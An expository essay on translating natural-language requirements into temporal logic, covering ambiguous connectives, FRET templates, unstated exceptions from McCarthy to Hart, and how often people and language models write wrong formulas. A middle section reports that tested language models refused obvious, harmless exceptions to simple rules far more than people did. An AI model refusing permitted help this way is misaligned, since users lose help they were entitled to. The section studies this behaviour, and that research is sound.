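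Hardware documents have a similar problem with the verb "hold". Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, list four plausible formulas for "signal READY holds":

| Formula | What "holds" means | A trace that satisfies only this formula |
|---|---|---|
| READY | is true now | {READY}, ∅, ∅, … |
| X READY | is true at the next step | ∅, {READY}, ∅, … |
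| G READY | is true from now on | none |
| READY ↔ X READY | keeps its present value for one step | ∅, ∅, ∅, … |

G READY entails the other three formulas, so no trace can satisfy only G READY. The last formula is the most surprising, because a signal that is never true satisfies it. Logicians use "holds" to mean "is true", but an engineer may use it to mean "doesn't change". Both uses are standard in their own fields, and hardware specifications draw on both fields.

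Choices like these accumulate in long documents. Mendoza and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to translate the specification of one component of a widely used chip bus, and it generated more than 100,000 distinct candidate formulas. Many of them were presumably mistakes, so the number is a poor measure of how ambiguous the English was. Still, there are far too many candidates for a person to read one by one.

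### When the trace ends

On a finite trace, the end can serve as the missing deadline. Greenman and colleagues, in their comparison of finite and infinite traces, describe a philosopher who wants to eat her ice cream before it melts. Let w mean "she wants to eat" and e mean "she is eating". If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(w → F e) is enough. On an infinite trace, the same formula lets her start eating a week later. To recover the original meaning, they add a proposition m for "the ice cream has melted" and write

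¬m ∧ F m ∧ G(m → G m) ∧ G(m ∨ (w → F(e ∧ ¬m))).

The first three parts establish that the ice cream melts once and for all, and the last requires her to eat it before then.

The same approach helps with the robot in the lobby. If its trace ends when the building closes, l W c means "wait until the courier arrives or the building closes", so the robot doesn't have to wait overnight. F c means that the courier arrives by closing time. The courier can still fail to come, so l U c remains unrealizable, but a tester can detect the failure at the end of the day.

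Other formulas no longer work as intended when the trace is finite. "Whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that" becomes G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)). A blinking light satisfies this formula on an infinite trace. On a finite trace, only a light that never turns red can satisfy it, because each red step requires another red step two steps later and the trace eventually ends. The formula fails there because X p requires a next step to exist. Logics for finite traces therefore also have a weak next, which requires p at the next step only if there is one.

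The instruction "green is on in the final state" has no faithful translation on infinite traces, because they have no final state. On finite traces, F G green expresses it. The same formula is legal on infinite traces but means something different, so copying a formula from one tool to another can change its meaning.

### "If", or "if and only if"?

A condition also leaves open when the consequence must follow and whether it may happen without the condition. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, give the example "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown". Reading this as a plain implication permits error messages when there is no error, while reading it as "if and only if" forbids them.

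They put both questions to 104 people who write, check or implement requirements at work. Each person read 12 conditional sentences. Four came from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, four came from aerospace documents, and four were the car-door sentences with abstract names in place of the events. In 46.9% of the answers, respondents thought the consequence would not happen without the condition, which is the "if and only if" reading. In 51%, they thought the sentence left this undefined. The remaining 2.1% picked an option that served as an attention check. Respondents disagreed even on the car-door sentences, which everyone could be expected to understand, with 54.3% of answers favouring "if and only if" and 45% undefined.

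Respondents also disagreed about timing. Across all sentences, 37.1% of answers put the consequence at some indefinite later point, 29.8% at the same time as the condition and 20.1% immediately afterwards, while 13% treated the order as irrelevant. The answers depended heavily on the connecting word. Most respondents took "while" to mean "at the same time", but hardly anyone took "after" that way. Interpretations of "if" and "when" were the least consistent. For one sentence with "when", 34 people chose "at the same time", 43 chose "immediately after" and 19 chose "at some later point". More than half of the respondents gave the same combination of answers to both questions for only two of the 12 sentences.

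These percentages are rough. Nearly all the respondents worked in Germany and were not native English speakers. Each connecting word appeared in only three sentences, so some differences between words may come from the particular sentences used. Still, international engineering teams write and read a lot of this kind of English, and a nearly even split is hard to explain as noise.

The stricter interpretation, "no error, no message", is also harder to formalize than it seems. Fischbach and colleagues propose G(¬e → ¬F m), where e is the error and m is the message. At any step without an error, this formula bans the message from then on, so a system that starts without an error may never show the message. Even an error at step 1 followed by a message at step 2 violates it. The formula ¬m W e, which allows no message before the first error, is closer to what the respondents seem to have meant.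 This doesn't affect the survey results, because respondents chose between answers in English.

People may be adding something to "if", rather than the word itself being ambiguous. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) takes this view of a related word, "unless". Its example is a sentence saying that Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. The sentence suggests that she won't attend from Rome, but the speaker can add without contradiction that she may still attend remotely. Philosophers call such a suggestion a conversational implicature, which is something listeners infer from an utterance that isn't part of what the words mean. "If" passes the same test, since one can say "if there is an error, show a message, and feel free to show messages at other times".

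Definitions are an exception. In "a number is even if it is divisible by 2", "if" clearly means "if and only if". *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two collections of English sentences paired with logical formulas, flags "X if P" as ambiguous for this reason and uses P → X when the context doesn't show which meaning is intended.

That default is linguistically defensible, but it may not match what the speaker meant. Another of the "unless" sentences is "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed". Taken literally, it requires the robot to open the curtains when the user is dressed but still allows it to open them when the user is undressed, which the instruction was presumably meant to prevent.

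### What templates can settle

One response is to have people write requirements from templates. In 1999, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of specification patterns based on industrial and academic examples. A writer picks a pattern, such as "p never happens" or "s follows p", and a scope, which is the part of the trace where the pattern applies, and the catalogue supplies the formula. For the requirement "nobody uses the lift between the alarm and the all-clear", the "between" scope applies the ban only if an all-clear eventually comes, while the "after … until" scope applies it even if the all-clear never comes. A writer who has to choose between these scopes will at least notice that the English sentence leaves this case open.

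Structured requirement languages go further and offer a restricted form of English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses one called FRETish. The tool splits each requirement into fields for scope, condition, component, timing and response, and generates temporal formulas from them (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*). It also shows an English explanation and a diagram, and lets the user try out example traces. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a collision warning.

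The scope is flight mode, and the condition is that another aircraft is within 250 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically. The remaining fields read "the aircraft shall within 3 seconds satisfy warning_alert".

Their semantics answers several of the questions above:

| Question | Answer in FRETish |
|---|---|
| Must the event after "until" happen? | no, "until" is weak |
| When does "always" begin in a conditional requirement? | when the condition first becomes true |
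| Does "if" forbid the response when the condition never occurs? | no |
| What does a requirement with no stated timing mean? | "eventually" |

Conrad and colleagues used a proof assistant to verify that the past-time formulas FRET generates match this semantics for all 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing, so a user can trust the translation from FRETish to those formulas. No such proof covers the translation from ordinary English to FRETish, and the answers in the table are conventions that another language could set differently. For example, according to Fischbach and colleagues, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, a set of sentence templates from which FRET borrowed ideas, treats a conditional as "if and only if".

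FRETish doesn't force writers to choose a timing either. Every requirement has a timing, but the writer can leave the field blank, and *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) still lists it as optional. If someone deletes "within 3 seconds" from the collision warning, the sentence is still valid, but the alert may come at any time before the flight ends. A blank scope field also has a default, which is the whole run. In one group of 42 requirements in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), 38 had no scope. A reader can't tell from a blank field whether the writer wanted the default or forgot to consider the question.

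Some of the conventions would surprise an ordinary reader. "After 1 step" forbids the response at the step when the condition becomes true and at the next step, then requires it at the step after that. "Within 3 seconds" requires nothing if flight mode ends less than 3 seconds after the aircraft enters the hazard zone.

FRET can also check whether requirements are realizable. The check would reject the courier requirement if someone wrote it with strong until, as l U c. It would accept F x → G y for the fire exits, because a controller can meet that requirement by never closing them. Realizability depends only on the formula and the division into inputs and outputs, so the check can't show whether the writer wanted the exits to close at night.

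An autopilot requirement from a set of Lockheed Martin test problems shows how much remains for people to decide. It states that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" when the pilot is not in control and the system has no failures. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, point out that "latch" leaves open both when the pull-up starts and how long it lasts. FRETish offers "upon", which triggers a response when the limit is first exceeded, and "whenever", which triggers one every time the condition is true, but the original sentence doesn't indicate which to use. Three FRETish versions of the requirement have appeared in print or in talks, and they put the pull-up at three different times:

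| Core of the FRETish version | When the pull-up must happen |
|---|---|
| always satisfy (limits & autopilot) => pullup | at the same step |
| upon limit, at next point pullup | one step later |
| if autopilot & limits, after 1 step satisfy autopilot & pullup | two steps later, and no sooner |

The first and third versions contradict each other whenever the limits are exceeded under autopilot, because one requires an immediate pull-up and the other forbids it. Both come from Mavridou's *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*. Mavridou first drew three interpretations of the English sentence as timelines and found that the existing autopilot model satisfied none of them. The third version came from analysing the model's counterexamples, and Mavridou describes it as "very different from the initial requirement".

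That version also has the same problem as the courier example. It requires the autopilot to still be in charge two steps after the trigger, so if the pilot takes back control before then, the requirement is false whatever the autopilot does. The word "latch" also suggests a pull-up that stays on, but a single step of pull-up satisfies the formula. FRETish gives each version an exact meaning, but engineers still have to decide which one they want, or whether the model was wrong.

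## What happens to exceptions that nobody states?

The engineers who formalized the autopilot requirement had a word, "latch", to argue about. Often, though, no word in the instruction hints at what is missing. Someone who says "always keep the door locked" would be appalled if an automatic lock kept it locked during a fire, but the sentence doesn't mention fires.

### "Always keep the door locked"

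The obvious translation is G locked, meaning the door is always locked, and few people would dispute that it matches the words. An exception for fire could be added in two ways. G(¬fire → locked) lets the system unlock the door during a fire, while G(locked ↔ ¬fire) requires it to. G locked entails the first formula, since a door that is always locked is locked whenever there is no fire, but it contradicts the second on every trace that contains a fire. An exception can therefore either loosen a rule or forbid what the rule required. All three formulas agree on traces without a fire, so a user could watch the lock for years without learning which one it follows.

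Next, someone inside collapses and a paramedic arrives. Let "medic" mean that a paramedic needs to get through the door. Then the lock breaks and no longer closes. The user presumably doesn't want the door left open to anyone, so the formula needs a substitute duty, such as posting a guard.

| Circumstances considered | Formula |
|---|---|
| none | G locked |
| fire | G(locked ↔ ¬fire) |
| fire, paramedic | G(locked ↔ ¬(fire ∨ medic)) |
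| fire, paramedic, broken lock | G(¬broken → (locked ↔ ¬(fire ∨ medic))) ∧ G(broken → guarded) |

Only the formula in the top row comes from the words "always keep the door locked". Nothing in that sentence corresponds to the proposition "guarded". The longest formula also introduces a mistake, because it requires a guard to stand at the door when the lock is broken and the building is on fire. Changing "broken" to "broken ∧ ¬fire" in the last part fixes that, but other cases remain. A thief could set off the fire alarm to unlock the door. The paramedic could be an impostor. The lock could also jam shut, which satisfies G locked but is the more dangerous fault in a fire.

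Listing exceptions has no natural stopping point. Circumstances can also combine, and 20 yes-or-no circumstances have over a million combinations. A closed list of exceptions fails when a case arises that its author didn't foresee.

A user who says "never visit both A and B" can choose from three formulas. But a list of exceptions to the door rule can include only those someone has already thought of, and a user's choice from that list doesn't show whether they want other exceptions too.

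G locked also fails to capture what the user wants, so a stricter formula is not always safer. It excludes traces the user would accept, in which the door opens for a paramedic, and admits traces the user would reject, in which the door stays locked during a fire.

### Why speakers leave exceptions out

Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) explains much of why people leave exceptions unstated. Listeners assume that speakers are cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the exchange needs and no more. In one of Grice's examples, a motorist says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be pointless if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so it carries the implicature that the garage is, or at least may be, open. This explains why nobody adds "except in a fire" to an instruction about a door, since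 the listener presumably doesn't need telling.

Kent Bach's "Conversational Impliciture" (1994) deals with something closer to a missing qualification. A mother tells a child with a cut finger, "You're not going to die." She means that the child won't die from this cut, not that the child will never die. Bach calls the unspoken part an impliciture because it is implicit in what she says, rather than a separate message that she implies. "Always keep the door locked" may similarly mean "Keep the door locked whenever the shop is closed."

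Both accounts concern what a speaker means, which may not include an exception for the paramedic. If the speaker has never thought about medical emergencies, their utterance contains no unstated exception for a listener to recover, even though they would accept the door being opened in such an emergency. One could reply that the exception follows from a general aim the speaker had, such as keeping people safe. That reply works well for a fire, but less well if a paramedic and an armed intruder are both outside, because keeping people safe is then a reason both to open the door and to leave it locked.

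Conventions can fill some of the gaps. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1985) imagines ordering a cage for a bird and receiving one without a top. The customer can refuse to pay, even though they never said that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the builder adds a top, the customer can't complain about the wasted money, because they should have said that the bird couldn't fly. Under this convention, each party knows what they may leave out, and it would work even if most caged birds were penguins. But a convention helps only when the parties share it, and there is no established convention about guarding a broken door.

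### McCarthy's "something" that prevents it

When researchers in artificial intelligence tried to write common sense in logic, they found that they could not list every condition a rule depends on. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). For example, a rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other to carry someone across a river, and someone can always think of another condition to add.

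McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. An "inventive dunce" suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nobody said there wasn't one. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. When shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Adding "there is no other way across and nothing goes wrong with the boat" would rule out these objections, but McCarthy regards this as cheating, because people understand the puzzle without it.

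He instead says that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then presumes that nothing does unless the known facts imply otherwise. He calls this presumption circumscription. In the 1985 paper, the "something" becomes a predicate ab, short for "abnormal".

For the door, let t range over steps, and let ab(t) mean that something at step t excuses an unlocked door. The rule is ∀t(¬ab(t) → locked(t)). Suppose the known facts about ab, written A(ab), are

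∀t(fire(t) → ab(t)) ∧ ∀t(medic(t) → ab(t)).

In ordinary logic, these facts leave open whether every other step is abnormal too, for some reason nobody has mentioned. The rule would then require nothing. Circumscription closes the gap with a schema that accepts any property Φ:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀t(Φ(t) → ab(t)) → ∀t(ab(t) → Φ(t)).

In words, if Φ satisfies the facts in place of ab, and Φ holds only where ab does, then Φ and ab hold at exactly the same steps. Let Φ(t) be fire(t) ∨ medic(t). A(Φ) is true because any step with a fire is a step with a fire or a paramedic, and so is any step with a paramedic. The second condition is also true because it restates the known facts. Therefore ab(t) holds only when there is a fire or a paramedic, and the rule requires a locked door at every other step.

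That conclusion is the same as a closed list of two exceptions would give, but this approach is easier to maintain. If someone adds broken(t) → ab(t), the presumption adjusts without anyone rewriting the locking rule. If nobody adds it, a broken lock counts as normal and the system is in breach. McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

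Another problem arises if A includes the locking rule itself. An unlocked door then implies that something is abnormal, and that abnormality excuses the unlocked door, so no trace can violate the rule. McCarthy avoids this in an example about stacking blocks by circumscribing over only the statements of what can prevent a move, such as a block being too heavy or having another block on top of it.

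In the later paper, McCarthy attaches ab to particular aspects of a thing, because everything is abnormal in some way. Any realistic specification would need this refinement, which lets it allow an unlocked door during a fire without also allowing a disconnected alarm. But someone still has to write the statements. In McCarthy's treatment of birds, each new kind that can't fly requires two more axioms.

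### A default and its defeat

Raymond Reiter put exceptions into the rules of inference. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule for doors could be

door(x) : M keep(x) / keep(x),

where keep(x) means that x should stay locked and M means "it is consistent with current beliefs that". The rule licenses the conclusion that a door should stay locked if nothing believed so far rules this out.

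Suppose the system's knowledge base contains the facts that the front door is a door and that fire → ¬keep(front). With no fact about a fire, the system derives keep(front). Then the fact that there is a fire is added. Now ¬keep(front) follows, so keep(front) is no longer consistent with the knowledge base and the default doesn't apply. Adding information has removed a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic.

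Defaults have an advantage over an explicit list of exceptions when information is incomplete. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* considers the rule that birds fly unless they are penguins, ostriches and so on. To conclude from this rule that a bird called Tweety flies, a reasoner must first prove that Tweety is none of these. A robot with a list of exceptions to the door rule would likewise have to rule out every one before locking the door. With a default, it can lock the door without first checking for a fire.

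Default logic can handle uncertainty about whether a stated exception has occurred, but not an exception that nobody has written down. If nobody writes fire → ¬keep(front), a fire is consistent with a locked front door, so the default still applies.

Defaults can also conflict. Suppose another rule concludes by default that a door should not stay locked when a paramedic needs to get through. When a paramedic arrives, both defaults are available, and whichever the system applies blocks the other. There are then two acceptable sets of beliefs, called extensions, one with the door locked and one with it unlocked. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, discuss the same pattern with full-time students, who typically don't have jobs, and adults, who typically do. Someone who is both probably doesn't have a job. To get that answer, they restrict the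 rule about adults to people who, as far as anyone knows, aren't students. The equivalent repair for the door is

door(x) : M(keep(x) ∧ ¬medic(x)) / keep(x),

which names the paramedic inside the locking rule. Reiter had earlier claimed that all naturally occurring defaults have the simpler form, without such a clause. Reiter and Criscuolo withdraw that claim, and warn that theories with the more complex rules may have no extension at all. The exceptions have returned to the rule itself, where someone has to add them one at a time.

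### Does the wording settle the case?

Friedrich Waismann's "Verifiability" (1945) gives a reason to doubt whether better definitions would make any of these exceptions unnecessary. Waismann asks what we would say about the cat next door if it grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. In a passage quoted in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, he then asks whether this would be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, a question that our use of the word "cat" has never settled.

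However tightly one defines an expression, some possible cases remain in which there is no right answer about whether it applies. Margalit's *Open Texture* explains that this is because nobody can envisage all the situations in which the question might come up. Waismann called this the porosity of concepts in German, and William Kneale suggested the English term "open texture", according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Waismann distinguished it from vagueness, which more precise rules can reduce. Replacing "a safe distance" with "two metres" makes an instruction less vague, but it doesn't settle what the distance is between a robot and a person wearing it as an exoskeleton.

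Open texture also affects the proposition "locked". An engineer has to decide whether a door counts as locked when the bolt is in place but a vandal has removed the glass. But open texture doesn't explain the fire, because the door in a burning building is locked by any definition, and the user objects to the rule rather than the description.

This distinction appears in a famous exchange in legal philosophy. In 1958, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In the penumbra, judges can't deduce the answer from the rule, so they have to consider what the answer ought to be.

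Lon Fuller replied in the same year with a case that doesn't fit neatly into either region. Local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller argued that easy cases under the rule are easy because we know what the rule is for, not because the word "vehicle" has a standard meaning.

Lon Fuller gave the example of a law that punishes sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a delayed train has fallen asleep sitting upright. Another man has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Under a formula such as G¬asleep, the passenger breaks the law and the man with the blanket doesn't, which is probably the wrong result in both cases.

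An ambulance answering a call inside the park is a clearer example of an unstated exception. An ambulance is obviously a "vehicle" in ordinary English, though *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over whether it counts as one. Defining "vehicle" to exclude ambulances on duty would produce the right result, but it would hide the exception in the definition, and fire engines would need the same exclusion. A child's motorized wheelchair in the park is harder to classify. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who want to get around rules, puts it under misleading or ambiguous phrasing, but it could also reasonably go under situations that the rule's author didn't consider. An example under that heading is a staff member who opens an exit marked "emergency only" during a fire drill, to get a wheelchair user out when the accessible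 route is blocked.

Hart returned to the topic in *The Concept of Law* (1961) and traced the difficulty to two limitations of lawmakers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are partly undecided. Lawmakers who ban vehicles from a park may not have weighed quiet against children's enjoyment until a child turns up with an electric toy car. A user who asks for a door to be kept locked is in the same position, so some exceptions don't exist yet because the user hasn't decided on them. Hart also insisted that a rule ending in "unless …" is still a rule. That may be true for a judge, but a model checker can't evaluate a condition that hasn't been specified.

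### "Unless that would be unreasonable"

The obvious way to replace the dots is with a general clause, which gives G(¬unreasonable → locked). This formula is short and covers cases that nobody has foreseen. But nobody has defined "unreasonable", so a checker can't evaluate the formula on a trace until someone has marked each state as reasonable or unreasonable. Marking the states takes all the judgement that listing the exceptions required.

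If the system sets the value of "unreasonable" itself, it can satisfy the formula by declaring every step unreasonable and leaving the door open. If a human supervisor sets it, the system can guarantee that the formula holds as long as the lock works, but the supervisor has to recognize each exception as it happens. McCarthy makes a related point about the sentence "a tool can be used unless something prevents it". Taken literally, it conveys no information, because it seems to mean only that the tool can be used unless it can't.

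Courts can apply words like "reasonable" in laws because they have the facts of a single case and months to consider them. An automatic lock has to open or stay shut while a paramedic waits outside.

A language model could supply the answer quickly, but different models may give different answers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge scenarios against 56 rules from a "constitution", a written list of principles. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the scenarios. This measure is sensitive, since it counts a single dissenter as disagreement. Still, those rules had a written text to interpret, and a bare "unreasonable" gives a model less guidance. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes early results from asking models about the scope of legal rules, such as whether a ban on vehicles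 in a park covers skateboards. The models' answers correlated somewhat with people's, but a model that had to answer yes or no sometimes gave an implausible answer.

### A cent over the limit

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested more directly what models do when a rule has an obvious exception that nobody stated. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a simple rule and six versions, of varying seriousness, of a case that breaks it. They asked 303 people in the United States and 13 language models for a yes-or-no decision. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake says not to pay more than $10, and in the mildest version the flour costs $10.01.

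| Rule | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| pay no more than $10 for flour | it costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| stop at a red light | someone has fainted on the pavement ahead | 83.3% |
| pay benefits only below an income threshold | the family earns $1 too much | 79.1% |
| accept returns only in original condition | the shirt arrived torn | 72.7% |
| deliver only within a set radius | the address is 0.01 miles outside | 59.6% |
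| deliver only within a set radius | the address is 15 miles outside | 9.4% |

People became stricter as the breach grew, but the models mostly refused regardless of its size. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and severity. Anthropic's did so in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason about consequences, it still declined to buy the flour, on the grounds that spending the extra cent might upset the friend and damage trust.

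Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Further training on people's answers helped much more. GPT-4o's gap fell from 42.6 points to 29.3 after training on 303 yes-or-no answers per scenario, and to 15.9 after training on 50 answers with explanations. Models trained on one scenario also improved on the others, where the average gap was 23.6 points. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical, but Gemini 2.5 Flash improved more without them. Its gap fell from 37.4 points to 16.2 with yes-or-no answers alone, and to 21.9 with explanations.

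These figures compare the models' choices with those of strangers, and the study didn't ask the people who made the rules. A friend with exactly $10 in cash might really mean $10. The forced choice also ruled out phoning the friend, which many people would do in the shop. The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind those available in late 2026, so current models may refuse at different rates.

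*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of the models. It builds on experiments in which people relied on both a rule's text and its purpose when judging whether someone had broken it. In one experiment, a rule bans shoes in an apartment, and participants are told that the aim is to keep the floor clean. Knowing the purpose probably makes such cases easier than the flour example, where the model has to guess why the friend chose $10. The study also finds that a model's answers vary less between runs than answers vary between people. This makes it easier to predict what a lock will do, but it could also hide disagreement among people about the case.

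Models can misapply exceptions even when they are written down. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models, including GPT-5.5, can check conversations against written policies. When the policies contained explicit exceptions, those exceptions became the main source of error for most models. The models often applied an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, and missed other details showing that it didn't apply. If "unless a paramedic needs to get in" were added to the instructions of a lock run by such a model, the lock might open for a visitor who merely mentions that a paramedic is on the way.

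## How often do people and language models write a formula that was not meant?

People and language models can write the wrong formula even for a short instruction with no missing exceptions. In two rounds of tests, students who had attended lectures on LTL got almost half of their formulas wrong, and researchers in another round got more than a quarter wrong. In two 2026 tests, the best language models translated 69% and 83% of sentences correctly. These figures depend heavily on which sentences are tested and who decides which formula is correct.

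### Students and specialists

Greenman and colleagues began the work behind *Little Tricky Logic* after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it.

In the first round, in 2020, 90 students in a logic course wrote quiz questions and answered each other's, producing 886 attempts to translate English into LTL. The researchers based the later rounds on the questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings, so the error rates below are probably higher than for randomly chosen sentences of the same length. On the other hand, the questions were about very simple systems, such as a panel with three coloured lights.

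| Participants | English to LTL, wrong | LTL to English, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud (2022) | 47% | 24% |

All the researchers had come across LTL before, and 22 of them worked at least partly in formal methods. Each wrote only two formulas, so the 28% represents about 16 answers.

Greenman and colleagues collected more than 3,000 answers from five groups for their later study of finite and infinite traces. One group consisted of people at a symposium on finite-trace logics in AI and some of their colleagues.

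| Group | Formulas written incorrectly | Traces misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 22 students in the UK (2023) | 21% | 2% |
| 18 students in the UK (2024) | 25% | 3% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 34% | 8% |
| 31 novices, before a lecture on LTL | 66% | 27% |
| 24 novices, after the lecture | 63% | 20% |

The specialists did worse than the UK students, but the comparison isn't fair. The students had just had lectures on the subject and answered the questions as homework, while the symposium survey began as a 15-minute exercise that fewer than half of the respondents finished in time. The groups also received different numbers of questions.

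Every group was much better at judging whether a trace satisfies a formula than at writing one. Guessing explains part of the gap, because a trace question has only two possible answers. But writing is also harder, because the formula has to classify every trace correctly. For "red cannot stay on for 3 states in a row", novices wrote G¬(X X X red) in 11 answers. They apparently took X X X red to mean three red steps, when it means that red will be on three steps from now. Their formula bans red from step 3 onwards but allows it at steps 0, 1 and 2, which the sentence forbids. The faulty formula for "exactly once", F(red ∧ X G ¬red), came from 14 people, including some in the symposium group.

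People who study these mistakes can make them too. *Little Tricky Logic* lists (G red) U ¬red as a common error and wrongly describes it as unsatisfiable. Any trace in which red is off at step 0 satisfies it, because G red only has to hold at earlier steps, and there are none.

### Missing operators and misread ones

Greenman and colleagues sorted the wrong answers with a set of labels. Two of them labelled answers independently and revised the labels' definitions until their agreement reached 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

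The most common label for wrong formulas was "implicit G", which covers answers that omit a necessary G or add one that doesn't belong. One task was to write that whenever red is on, blue is on at that step or a later one. A correct answer is G(red → F blue). Without the G, red → F blue applies only to step 0, so a trace where red first comes on at step 1 and blue never does still satisfies it. The label fits 64 of roughly 176 wrong formulas across the last three rounds, and every prompt produced at least one such answer. The mistake probably comes from English, where "when the light is red, stop" applies every time without the word "always".

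"Implicit F" is the same mistake with F. Dropping the F from the formula above gives G(red → blue), which requires blue to be on at the same step as red. This mistake was less common, with 13 answers.

Only two of the wrong formulas were labeled "weak U", for confusing U with W, but the mistake was far more common when people explained formulas in English. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud made it in their explanations. So the mistake may cause the most harm during review. An engineer who believes that U is weak could approve l U c for the robot in the lobby, thinking that it allows for a courier who never comes. Someone with this misconception can also write a correct formula. For example, (x U y) ∧ F y is equivalent to x U y, but someone who adds the redundant F y may believe that U alone doesn't guarantee y.

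Eighteen of the answers from the 57 students were "reasonable variants", which fit an unintended reading of the prompt. Not counting them as errors would lower that group's error rate from 47% to about 41%. After the researchers reworded some prompts, the label applied to only one answer in the next round and none in the last. In the later study, it applied to two of 232 wrong formulas. Alternative readings therefore explain few of the errors in these studies, but the researchers had worked to remove ambiguity from the prompts, which people who write real requirements often don't do.

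The participants also had no real system to specify and, in most cases, no tool that could show them what their formula meant. A model checker would have exposed some of the mistakes, but not a mistake that was also in the system's design, because the design would then satisfy the formula.

### How accurate are the models?

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,475 formulas with four English versions of each. A program generated the formulas at random, fixed rules turned them into stilted English, and three language models paraphrased the results. A translation counts as correct if it is equivalent to the original formula.

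| Model | Correct with no examples in the prompt | Correct with a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 59% |
| Mistral Medium | 51% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 47% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested. The length of the English text mattered much less once the researchers accounted for the formula's complexity. Some formulas contained 80 operators and propositions, and some nested temporal operators nine levels deep. People would not normally ask a robot to do anything nearly that complex.

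But more natural sentences were not easier to translate. When Bayat and colleagues turned formulas into instructions for a vehicle moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48% of the instructions correctly. This time the model also had to work out which propositions the words referred to. Translation was by far the weakest step in this system. The researchers' software found a working controller for 97% of the correctly translated instructions it supported, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

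Some of the failures in the main test came from the English paraphrases rather than the translations. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of the full set, which raised the average score by about 10 percentage points. Many of the originals had presumably not expressed the formula accurately, which would mean that language models also make mistakes when translating logic into English. The review could only raise scores, because it skipped any paraphrase for which at least one model's translation had been marked correct.

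Even the examples in the prompt are debatable. One translates "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as prop_1 → G prop_2, which constrains prop_2 only if prop_1 is true at step 0. Many people would want G(prop_1 → G prop_2), and a student who gave the shorter formula in the earlier studies might well have been labeled as making an "implicit G" answer.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave each of 15 requirements from real software documents to six models five times, in separate sessions, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 75%. For most models, at least one of the five attempts was correct for 93% of the requirements, but someone would still have to recognize a correct one.

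The hardest requirement for the models was short. It permits manual override except under two conditions, abbreviated EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of the attempts were correct, and a typical wrong one was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

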